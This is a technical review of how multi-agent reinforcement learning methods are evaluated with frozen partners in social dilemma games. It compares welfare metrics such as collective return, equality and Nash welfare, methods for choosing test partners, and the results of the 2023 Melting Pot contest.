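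It is therefore hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the method and how much from the range of players it trained with. The Overcooked results show how much that range can matter. AnyPlay and TrajeDi did well with a scripted partner that only delivered soup but struggled with one that only put onions in the pot. Long and colleagues attribute this to the baselines' training pools, which rarely contained policies that used the pot.

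One of their experiments does suggest that the method itself helps. They removed the role predictor and the meta-learning, which is the part of training that teaches the policy to adapt during play. Each role then played 1,000 episodes with each of the eight roles. The average rewards were much lower than with the full method, and some were negative. However, the partners in this experiment were the method's own roles, not the three frozen partners. A more direct check would be to add competitive and sadistic policies to a baseline's pool and repeat the Harvest test.

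### Clean Up: almost the same order with every partner

| Learner | Selfish partner | Prosocial partner | Inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyPlay | 11.58 (8.41) | 2.42 (12.16) | −1.90 (4.21) |
| TrajeDi | −3.41 (20.87) | −23.00 (16.49) | −22.30 (13.05) |
| BRDiv | 8.56 (10.36) | 2.03 (17.47) | −5.38 (9.41) |
| HSP | 10.90 (9.04) | 8.15 (11.86) | −1.20 (3.98) |
| Role Play, 0° | 13.23 (11.05) | 24.37 (13.45) | 8.55 (11.16) |
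| Role Play, 45° | 23.35 (13.93) | 38.09 (7.71) | 23.42 (6.65) |
| Role Play, 90° | 22.73 (12.58) | 39.53 (6.99) | 18.64 (10.65) |

In Clean Up, the three versions of Role Play take the first three places with every partner, BRDiv is always sixth and TrajeDi is always last. The only changes between partners are that the top two methods swap places, as do AnyPlay and HSP. The rank correlation between the orders for any two partners, which is 1 when the orders are identical, is at least 0.93 in Clean Up and between 0.21 and 0.57 in Harvest.

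The likely reason is that a pair in Clean Up needs somebody to clean the river, whoever the partner is. According to Long and colleagues, Role Play cleans all the time with both the selfish partner and the inequity-averse one, which harvests whenever there are apples. With the prosocial partner, it cleans while the partner harvests, then harvests once the partner leaves the orchard. The baselines never learned a reliable way to divide the work. In Harvest, no single skill is as important. A learner has to show restraint with one partner and avoid another's beam.

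In Clean Up, Long and colleagues replaced the beam with standing still for the selfish and inequity-averse partners, which had otherwise become unresponsive after training. This change also made the two partners more alike. Without a beam, an envious partner can do little about a player who is ahead beyond eating apples, which a selfish partner can also do.

Every baseline still scored between 12 and 19 points lower with the inequity-averse partner than with the selfish one. This may be because a selfish partner will clean if the learner doesn't, as one agent always did in the selfish pairs that Wei and colleagues trained. An inequity-averse partner has less reason to clean, since each apple the learner then eats lowers the partner's reward by five times what the partner gains from eating one itself.

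Role Play's lead also depended on the partner. Its prosocial version beat the best baseline by 12 points with the selfish partner, 25 with the inequity-averse one and 30 with the prosocial one. All four baselines did worse with the prosocial partner than with the selfish one, while every version of Role Play did better. A partner trained on shared reward may have learned only one part of a joint routine, which would make it useful only to a learner that can do the rest.

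The negative totals suggest that the baselines' training failed. If only the beam takes away points, the baselines must have fired it when they played with the selfish and inequity-averse partners, because those partners couldn't. Yet the baselines had trained on the joint total, so every shot that lost points counted against them. With the inequity-averse partner, a learner that stood still for the whole episode would have finished with a total of at least 0, higher than any of the four baselines. Role Play's large lead in Clean Up was therefore over weak competitors.

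### Who got the points

With the selfish partner in Clean Up, the prosocial version of Role Play has the highest collective return, 23.35. But if it cleans all the time, nearly all of that return goes to the partner. AnyPlay and its partner earned only 11.58 together. If AnyPlay collected a quarter of that, its own return would be about 3, compared with almost zero for Role Play, and it would rank higher by focal return. The table doesn't include individual returns, so we can't check this.

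The altruistic version has good reason to clean because its utility includes 70% of the partner's reward. If the partner collects all 22.73 points, the learner's utility is about 16, although its score in the game is 0. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar agent, which harvests no apples in Clean Up but receives part of the reward for each apple its co-players harvest. The players in that paper exchange reward during training, whereas the learner in the test with frozen partners gets no share of what its partner earns, and its utility is only a quantity used in its own training.

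The top score in Harvest has the same problem. HSP scored highest with the selfish partner, but Long and colleagues write that HSP and AnyPlay learned to avoid confrontation and contributed little to the collective reward. Presumably the partner did most of the harvesting. Five learners scored between 19.7 and 21.7 with this partner, which may be roughly what the partner earns when no other agent interferes.

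A group can earn more when some agents stay out of the way. In a seven-player version of Harvest, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* compared agents that exchanged increasing shares of their reward. Their total reward rose from 208 when each agent kept 46% of its own reward to 540 when it kept 29%, which was still less than a single trained agent could harvest alone. Even with reward shared equally, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner.

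For this reason, the Harvest test should have included a learner that stands still. It might have done well with the selfish partner, and perhaps better with the inequity-averse one, which would never have had less reward than the learner. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell whether a score of 20 reflects any skill.

The choice of score also affects which version of Role Play looks best. The individualistic version has the lowest collective return of the three in all six columns. But when Long and colleagues had the eight roles play with one another and recorded each role's own reward, the individualistic role earned the most. The altruistic role did poorly in Harvest, where it looked after others "often to its own detriment". In Clean Up, individualistic and competitive agents benefited from the cleaning done by prosocial and altruistic agents without giving anything up themselves.

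### Does Role Play "consistently" beat the baselines?

Long and colleagues write in the abstract that Role Play "consistently outperforms strong baselines when interacting with unseen agents", and they repeat this claim on the project's website. When they discuss the table, they call its performance in the two games "comparable", which describes the Harvest results more accurately.

Some version of Role Play has the highest average in five of the six columns, but picking the best of its three versions in each column gives it three chances to win while each baseline gets one. It is fairer to compare each version separately. The altruistic version beats all four baselines in five columns, although its lead with the prosocial partner in Harvest is only 0.71. The prosocial and individualistic versions each beat all four baselines in four columns. Role Play did clearly better than the baselines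 in Clean Up and with the inequity-averse partner in Harvest. With the selfish and prosocial partners in Harvest, its two best versions roughly tied with three of the baselines.

The baselines had one advantage, because they trained on exactly the total that the test measured. None of the Role Play versions in the table did. The prosocial version gives the partner's reward too little weight, and the altruistic version gives it too much. All the methods used the same network architecture, and Role Play needed one stage of training while each baseline needed two. These facts strengthen the result, but they don't make up for baselines that seem to have lost points by firing a beam for no reason.

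A more basic weakness is that the test uses a single policy for each type of partner. The selfish partner that Long and colleagues froze seems to have eaten while the learner cleaned. Another training run might have produced a selfish partner that cleans. A learner that never cleans would do better with that partner, which could change the ranking.

Inequity-averse policies can vary just as much. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested a version in which agents estimate how well others are doing instead of observing their rewards. In Clean Up, agents without memory earned nothing, while agents with memory recovered to about 400 apples. The agents saw only part of the map and misjudged the value of what others could see, so they reacted to inequality that did not exist. A tester who froze a policy from each group would have two inequity-averse partners with the same formula but very different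 effects on a learner.

The printed table therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. It tests seven learners with three fixed partner policies, one of each type, and the ranking in Harvest depends mostly on one of those policies. Testing with several policies of each type, from separate training runs, would show whether the differences between columns come from the partners' rewards or from the particular policies that training happened to produce.

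Long and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with all three partners since then.

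## What collective return hides about who gets the reward

A learner that cleans the river for a selfish partner can have the same collective return as one that shares the apples with it, because a total doesn't depend on how the players divide it. Researchers use three other scores that do. The lowest return is simply what the poorest player earned. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

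equality = 1 − Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣRᵢ),

where the first sum counts every pair of players twice, once in each order. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

Nash welfare = (R₁ · R₂ · … · R_N)^(1/N).

Suppose two players earn 10 each in one game, and 0 and 24 in another.

| Score | Returns of (10, 10) | Returns of (0, 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 20 | 24 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.5 |
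| Lowest return | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 0 |

Only collective return is higher for (0, 24). Nash welfare falls to zero because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

With this formula, equality can't fall below 1/N unless somebody has a negative return, so a pair in which one player got everything still scores 0.5. Wei and colleagues divide by 2(N − 1) instead of 2N, which gives (0, 24) an equality of 0. Two papers can therefore report different equality values for the same returns.

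*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) compares learners using a family of measures that includes collective return, Nash welfare and the lowest return. The family sums Rᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α) over the players, or log Rᵢ when α is 1. At α = 0 the sum is collective return, and at α = 1 it ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. As α grows, only the lowest return matters. In the example, (10, 10) overtakes (0, 24) at an α of about 0.21, well below the value of 1 that corresponds to Nash welfare.

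Another option is to sort the players from poorest to richest and give the poorer ones more weight in the sum. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as the generalized Gini welfare function. If the weights add up to 1, (10, 10) scores higher when the poorer player's weight is above 7/12.

### A reversed ranking in Clean Up

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* shows how much the choice of score can matter. It mainly tests whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In Clean Up, groups of five agents trained together, each with its own network. Some learners were given the true rewards of the other four agents. The rest saw what the other four observed and did, but had to estimate their rewards. Each of these learners learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applied the same predictor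 to the other agents' experience.

Each learner applied one of three social preferences using the others' true or estimated rewards. The preferences were inequity aversion, the weighted-sum form of social value orientation, and benevolence, in which an agent gains when the others' average reward rises. Learners given true rewards always used them in the training reward. Learners that estimated rewards used the estimates either there or directly in the policy update, which then gives an action more credit if the others do better than expected afterwards.

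The researchers tuned each learner on three random seeds and trained the chosen setting on eight new ones. These are the results when agents saw the whole map and the researchers chose settings by collective return:

| Preference | Others' rewards | Where they enter | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | True | Reward | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent | Estimated | Reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
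| Social value orientation | True | Reward | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated | Reward | 1,357 | 72 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimated | Reward | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| Benevolent | Estimated | Policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated | Policy update | 1,205 | 210 | 84 |
| Inequity-averse | True | Reward | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimated | Policy update | 590 | 102 | 40 |
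| None (selfish) | Not used | – | 248 | 37 | 5 |

Leaving the selfish agents aside, the four learners with the highest collective return are the four with the lowest Nash welfare. In the most productive group, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the poorest earned nothing at all. The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards collected 12% fewer apples, but its poorest agent earned 252, close to the average of 271. (This learner also counted what an agent could expect to earn soon, so it didn't mistake a cleaner for an agent that had permanently fallen behind.)

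The difference in how the agents split the reward is also more certain than the difference in the total. The 95% intervals for collective return overlap, at 1,530 ± 289 for the benevolent learner with true rewards and 1,286 ± 141 for the one with estimates in the policy update. Their intervals for Nash welfare, 70 ± 34 and 214 ± 15, are far apart.

How fairly rewards are shared seems to depend more on a learner's preference and how it enters training than on whether the learner sees true rewards or uses estimates. Two of the four most unequal learners used estimates, and in groups of three, an inequity-averse learner with true rewards had the highest Nash welfare, 265. The learners also differ in their tuned settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

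The pattern held when each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window. Among benevolent agents without memory, the group with true rewards collected about 1,900 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing. The group with estimates in the policy update collected about 1,280. With recurrent networks, which give agents a memory, the group with true rewards collected 2,196 apples and its poorest agent again got nothing. The group with estimates collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any learner in that setting, 224.

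All the agents in these groups trained together, so the reversal shows a fault in collective return as a score rather than an effect of frozen partners. The fault also matters when partners are frozen, because the learner may be the player left with nothing.

In groups of seven, the alternative scores also disagreed with one another. The equality figures below follow from the returns in the last column.

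| Learner | Collective return | Equality | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Returns, richest to poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 2,609 | 0.68 | 80.1 | 0 | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,953 | 0.71 | 198.5 | 34 | 426, 409, 383, 352, 285, 64, 34 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward | 1,069 | 0.93 | 151.1 | 116 | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 |

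Each of these learners comes first on at least one score. The two benevolent groups have nearly the same equality score, although two agents in one of them earned nothing. The lowest earner in the inequity-averse group earned more than the lowest earner in any other group, but the group's highest earner made only about half as much as the middle agent in the group above it.

### Choosing a learner by a different score

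The score used to choose settings during tuning also affects which learner a researcher ends up with. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* compared 108 settings for groups of five in Clean Up. The best by collective return was a learner with true rewards and a social value orientation, while the best by Nash welfare was an inequity-averse learner with estimated rewards. In the new runs, the inequity-averse learner collected 4% fewer apples (1,353 against 1,405) but had four times the Nash welfare.

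Changing the score helped much less when choosing settings for a single learner. Both scores led to the same setting for 16 of 21 learners. For the benevolent learner with true rewards, choosing by Nash welfare lowered the collective return from 1,530 to 1,159 and raised the poorest agent's return only from 0 to 3. For the learner with true rewards and a social value orientation, the setting chosen by Nash welfare turned out to have the higher collective return, 1,710, and a slightly lower Nash welfare, 61 instead of 65. Three tuning seeds are probably too few to choose reliably between similar settings.

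Optimizing for the poorest agent from the start can do more. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) found this in a ten-player Clean Up where agents lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam. One language model wrote a program that controlled all ten agents. A second model, working as a coding agent, repeatedly revised the first model's instructions, feedback and tools to raise either the total reward per step or the lowest return of any agent.

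| Model writing the program | Goal | Total reward per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, optimizing the lowest return instead of the total gained the poorest agent about 500 points and lost the group only 1% of its reward. Programs optimized for the total kept the same agents cleaning for the whole episode. In three of the four runs that optimized the lowest return, the agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth they alternated as a group between cleaning and eating.

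Sonnet's programs lost more collective return when they split rewards evenly, apparently because Sonnet had trouble writing the rotation. Each row averages only two runs. A single program also controls every agent, so none can refuse its turn. The experiment shows that agents in Clean Up can split rewards evenly with little loss of collective return, but it doesn't show that separately trained agents would learn to do so.

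### Who does the work

Equality of reward doesn't show who cleaned, so Wei and colleagues also applied the Gini formula to the number of cleaning actions. Their measure is 1 if both agents clean equally often and 0 if one does all the cleaning. It was 0 for agents trained on selfish or shared reward, 0.22 for inequity-averse agents and 0.74 for agents with the combined altruism and fairness reward.

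The inequity-averse pairs had an equality of reward of 0.60, so they divided the apples much more evenly than the work. Wei and colleagues explain that the free-riders mostly left some apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean. Sharing the work also made cleaning more productive. Each cleaning action brought in 1.03 apples with the combined reward, compared with 0.64 with shared reward.

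For larger groups, Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners in OpenSocialJax:

effective number = 1 / Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste that the group removed. Five agents with equal shares give 5, and a single cleaner gives 1. Shares of 60%, 20%, 20%, 0 and 0 give 2.3. (Kim and Sycara measure the spread of rewards with Jain's index, which is the same formula applied to shares of reward and divided by the number of players.)

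The number may be low because one agent cleans so well that the others aren't needed, or because the others are free-riding while the river gets dirtier. Guo and colleagues look at total cleaning to tell these cases apart.

Total cleaning isn't enough on its own either. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues counted about 110 cleaned river tiles for agents trained on shared reward, and 107 for agents trained to value a co-player's apple half as much as their own. The first group's return was 970, and the second's was 1,780.

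None of these measures shows whether the agents that clean are also the ones that get little reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports the share of cleaning done by the two poorest of the five agents, which would be 40% if the work were split equally. The share was 96% for benevolent agents with true rewards, 89% for benevolent agents with estimated rewards in the policy update, and 51% for inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards. The benevolent agents had three times the Nash welfare with estimated rewards as with true ones, but only because the eaters left more apples for the two poorest agents, which still did nearly all the cleaning.

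Agents can also share work by taking turns, which shows up only in averages over several episodes. Suppose two agents earn (20, 0) in one episode and (0, 20) in the next. The Nash welfare of each episode is 0, but their average returns are (10, 10), with a Nash welfare of 10. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging returns before applying a welfare formula like this one. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also averages first, and doing so matters most in its game Escape Room.

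There, at least three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent at the door then earns 10. The highest possible total is 17 per episode, regardless of which three agents pull. Without further help, successful groups reached 17 with the same three agents pulling the lever every time. The researchers then gave each agent a record of what every agent had earned in past episodes, and reduced the value of an agent's gains when it had earned more than the others.

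For the inequity-averse learner, the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total return fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled only some of the time, so too few or too many often pulled at once. Exactly three pulled on the first step in only 18% of episodes.

### When the total is the right goal

An even split can lower the collective return, as in Kim and Sycara's version of Coins. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green, and a player still loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Suppose 16 coins appear and the players pick up all of them. Each green coin the red player takes gives it 1 point and leaves the green player 3 points worse off, counting the 2-point penalty and the 1 point it would have earned from the coin.

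| Green coins taken by red | Green's return | Red's return | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 3.5 (on average) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The top row has the highest total, the middle row has the highest Nash welfare, and the worst-off player gets the most in the bottom row. But if the players could share their points afterwards, the top row would give them 8 each, far better than 4.5 each. The best argument for collective return is that when somebody can redistribute the reward, the group should first earn as much as possible. For example, if five warehouse robots have one owner, it makes no difference which robot earns the reward.

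Kim and Sycara's agents did learn to take only their own colour when they trained on the total return. With the method Kim and Sycara propose, the agents' returns were almost equal. The method checks whether a policy change that helps the agent would hurt the group, or the reverse. If so, it improves whichever of the two returns is lower and removes the part of the change that would reduce the other. In a four-player Clean Up, the method achieved about the same total return as training on the total, with a Gini coefficient of 0.22 instead of 0.56. Fairness therefore lowers the total return a lot in this version of Coins but very little in Clean Up.

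Redistribution can also raise the total reward. The SocialJax agents that earned 1,780 exchanged part of their reward during training, and without any exchange they earned nothing. Kim and Sycara still leave such gifts out when they measure fairness, because a gift isn't part of the reward the game gives. Whether they are right depends on what the reward represents, since a player can pass on money but not a meal it has already eaten.

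In a test with frozen partners, nobody redistributes the reward. Ranking learners by collective return therefore makes sense only if the tester expects redistribution in the situation the test is meant to represent, or doesn't care who gets the reward.

Collective return is also easy to calculate and explain, and it works with negative returns. It is the sum of the rewards at each step, so an agent can train on it directly. Nash welfare and similar scores depend on the whole episode, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* points out that they can't be divided into rewards for single steps.

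### Where the other scores go wrong

A group can score high on equality while everyone in it earns little. In Wei and colleagues' two-player Harvest, selfish agents had an equality of 0.99 and earned 0.49 per step, while agents with the combined reward had 0.96 and earned 0.72. In Kim and Sycara's Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had the most equal rewards of seven methods, measured by Gini coefficient, but poor returns. One of Gallego's comparison runs ended with all ten agents cleaning and none eating. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the group lost 2.87 points per step.

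The equality measure is also unreliable when there is little to divide, as Guo and colleagues note for OpenSocialJax. If five players eat only three apples, even the most equal division gives an equality of 0.6. When some returns are negative, the formula can give meaningless values. Returns of (−10, 12) give an equality of −4.5, and (−12, 10) give 6.5, although the gap between the players is the same. Several of Gallego's groups had an equality below zero.

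Nash welfare avoids the problem of equal poverty, since it rises with each player's return, but it depends on where zero is. If both players in the opening example get 25 extra points, the two pairs of returns become (35, 35) and (25, 49), and both have a Nash welfare of 35. With more than 25 extra points, the unequal pair scores higher, even though the players' behaviour hasn't changed. In a game such as Clean Up, zero has a natural meaning, because a player that eats nothing gets nothing. In Escape Room, where pulling the lever costs a point, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* adds 5 to every return before calculating Nash welfare, and a different number would give different scores.

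The paper's formula also adds 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtracts 1 at the end, so a single zero return doesn't make the whole score zero. This is why the benevolent group whose poorest agent earned nothing still had a Nash welfare of 70. Similarly, (0, 24) scores 4 instead of 0, which is 40% of the score for (10, 10). If each apple were worth 100 points instead of 1, that share would be only about 5%.

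The other adjustment counts negative returns as zero, so a player that loses 500 points lowers the score no more than one that earns nothing. In seven-player Harvest, the benevolent learner with estimates in the reward had an average collective return of −1,604 and a Nash welfare of 15. The one with true rewards had a collective return of 657 and a Nash welfare of 5.6. The −1,604 average has an interval of ±4,721, so a few runs with heavy use of the fining beam probably caused most of the loss, and they hardly affected Nash welfare.

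The Harvest results also show that high Nash welfare isn't proof of cooperation. The highest Nash welfare, 42, came from a control whose agents only rescaled their own reward and used no information about the others. For three learners that used estimates in the reward, choosing settings by Nash welfare made the agents more equal by reducing the harvest to about what selfish agents collect. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* therefore reports Nash welfare together with the collective return and the lowest return.

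Equality, lowest return and Nash welfare all stay the same when two players swap returns. That is reasonable for judging a society, but in a test with frozen partners, a result of (0, 24) gets the same score whether the learner was exploited or exploited its partner. To tell which happened, readers need the focal return and the partner return separately. If a paper reports every player's return, readers can calculate these and all the other scores themselves.

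## Choosing and weighting a set of test partners

In the 2024 Harvest test, the ranking depended largely on a single partner policy, so a tester who had frozen different policies might have reported a different winner. Researchers have looked for less arbitrary ways to choose test partners and weight the results. Much of this work was done on purely cooperative games, and not all of it applies to games where interests conflict.

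### Choosing partners by their best responses

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for testing learners in Overcooked and a football game. The toolkit creates many candidate partners and keeps a small, varied subset.

1. Draw a random reward r + w · φ for each candidate. Here r is the game's shared reward, φ records which events happened in a step, such as picking up a plate, and w adds a bonus or penalty for a few of them. Keeping r in the sum discourages sabotage.
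2. Train the candidate on this reward alongside a second agent that receives only r. The second agent approximates the candidate's best response, the policy that earns the most with it.
3. Let each pair play, and count how often each event occurs in the best response's play. These counts form a list θᵢ.
4. Compare every two best responses by multiplying their counts event by event and adding up the products: Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.
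5. For any subset of candidates, calculate the determinant of the matching part of K. This is the subset's best-response diversity. The toolkit samples many subsets, favouring large determinants, and keeps the best one.
6. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, which earn about half as much with the same best responses.

Suppose there are only two kinds of event, and three best responses have counts of (10, 0), (9, 1) and (0, 10). For two best responses with counts (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is (ad − bc)². It is 100 for the first and second, 8,100 for the second and third, and 10,000 for the first and third, so the toolkit would favour the first and third. Two identical best responses give 0. Any subset with more partners than kinds of event also gives 0, so the number of kinds the designer lists limits the size of the test set.

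The toolkit compares best responses because partners that behave differently may still have the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always-cooperate and always-defect behave in opposite ways, but the best response to both is to defect. Selecting for best-response diversity would therefore favour adding a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat. But it would treat the other two as duplicates and might drop always-defect, the only one of the three partners against which a learner playing tit-for-tat would behave differently from one that always cooperates. Anyone testing learners in mixed-motive games would have to add such partners by hand.

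The toolkit also divides the learner's return with each partner by the best response's return with that partner, then averages the middle half of the results. This keeps skilled partners, with whom everybody earns more, from dominating the average. The division can matter in mixed-motive games too. In the ten-round tournament with equal shares, the best possible scores are 50 with always-cooperate, 10 with always-defect and 32 with tit-for-tat. Always-defect leads tit-for-tat by 24.7 to 23.0 on plain averages, but the two tie at 0.81 when each score is divided by the best possible one.

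To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues also had people play with five of the learners in two Overcooked kitchens. The table shows the rank correlation between the learners' ranking with each set of partners and their ranking with people.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by best-response diversity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Policies trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
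| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five learners would reach 0.90 or more, so the agreement in both kitchens is probably not luck. But the advantage over imitations of people comes from one kitchen.

If the game is too easy, even well-chosen partners won't reveal much difference between training methods. In two of the standard kitchens, learners trained only in self-play did well even with the selected partners, so the test barely separated the methods.

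*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reuses this selection method for its test set. Its learner trains on other partners from the same pool of candidates, so the test partners are new to it but were made in the same way as its training partners. The Role Play results had a similar problem.

### Partners from other methods, and partners that adapt

Test partners can also come from other training methods. Lucas and Allen (2022) proposed a measure called one-sided cross-play, in which the learner plays with agents whose training methods were not designed for play with unfamiliar partners. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, used 40 such partners from four self-play methods in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

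| Learner | Cross-play within the method | One-sided cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT (the paper's own method) | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning falls from first place to last because its separately trained agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other but badly with the 40 partners. Hui and colleagues' conclusion that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination seems too strong, because partners from self-play often have arbitrary habits that a sensible stranger wouldn't share. The researchers acknowledge that such partners can't represent every stranger, and they report both scores. ScaPT's lead over MEP in the last column is far smaller than the standard errors of about 3.

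*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, held-out cross-play, in which the partners come from other methods designed for unfamiliar partners.

The partners can also adapt during play. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains each test partner to follow some conventions but not others. The partner's parameters stay frozen, but its behaviour depends on what the learner does. A good learner has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and steer towards the most valuable of them. The score is again the learner's return divided by the highest return possible with that partner, so a learner isn't penalised if its partner can't follow the best convention overall.

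### Training with varied social value orientations

In their 2023 experiment, Madhushani and colleagues used their frozen bots with varied social value orientations to train a learner rather than test one. They trained the learner on its own reward, then tested it in Melting Pot scenarios. For comparison, they trained other learners with only selfish bots. They also trained a version of each kind of learner with earlier, less skilled copies of its bots added. They repeated the process with three random seeds.

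The games were two-player versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the five-player Externality Mushrooms. Some mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms reward only the player who eats them, some reward everybody, and some reward only the other players. This game also had a fifth bot, at 90°. In each scenario, the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

| Training partners | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
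|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied bots | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Varied bots and earlier copies | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Selfish bots and earlier copies | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| The test partners themselves (exploiter) | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Varied bots beat selfish ones in only two of the table's eight comparisons, by 0.020 in Stag Hunt and 0.007 in Externality Mushrooms. The table gives no margins of error, so either lead could be due to chance. This is weaker support than Madhushani and colleagues suggest when they say that variety improved results "in some situations". Earlier copies of the bots made a much bigger difference in Externality Mushrooms than variety did, raising scores by 0.145 with varied bots and 0.234 with selfish ones.

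Training with varied bots did change how the learners behaved. In Stag Hunt, the selfish bots all defected, so a learner trained with them defected against everybody. The learner trained with varied bots tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but it still sometimes cooperated with defectors, which may explain why its lead was small. Madhushani and colleagues write that this does not reduce the learner's reward, but under their payoffs, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting earns 2.

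In Chicken, which learner scored higher depended on the mix of test partners. The learner trained with varied bots did better with unconditional cooperators, because it defected and earned 5 instead of 3. With partners that cooperated about 40% of the time, it defected too often. Cooperating with such a partner earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 on average, while defecting earns 0.4 × 5 = 2. Most of the test partners always or usually defected, so the learner trained with selfish bots had the higher average score.

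In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where none of the varied bots reciprocated, every learner always defected. But six of the ten test scenarios for each two-player game used reciprocating partners, which either played some form of tit-for-tat or defected for good after one or two defections. Selecting bots by their best responses could have exposed this gap before training.

### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

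*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested learners with hidden partners in four games: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a sixteen-player berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms, where nine players claim walls for reward. Teams first practised on 22 public scenarios. Then, for ten days, they received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents. Finally, each team chose up to three entries, which the organisers ran on all 51 hidden scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. The 51 included the earlier 12, so teams had been able to tune their agents to nearly a quarter of the final test.

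The organisers rescaled each focal return so that the worst baseline from Melting Pot 2.0 scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the results. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and several of these sets depended on telling learners from partners. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They took any neighbour that did not do the same to be a partner and attacked it. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the river started cleaning. These two went off to eat once they had seen enough other players in the water. This could get reciprocating partners to start cleaning while the learners ate.

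One of Melting Pot's safeguards is that an agent that exploits everybody also hurts other learners. Such signals get around this by letting an agent recognise the other learners and exploit only the test partners.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose own agents earned high returns often left their partners with low returns, especially when those agents followed hand-written rules. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked entries game by game and used several measures of social welfare. They had defined cooperative intelligence as reaching one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they scored only each entry's own success and relied on the choice of scenarios to ensure that this success also promoted social welfare.

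### Estimating abilities from scenario scores

An average score over 51 scenarios can't show why an entry did well. Tešić and colleagues therefore used measurement layouts, statistical models that estimate an agent's abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. The organisers had labelled each scenario with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Some labels always appeared together, so Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates. They then kept the seven demands that were associated with lower scores.

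For each entry, the model has an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for every demand j, and a base chance ρ for demands that are absent. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

expected score = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇, where λⱼ is θⱼ if the scenario has demand j and ρ if it doesn't.

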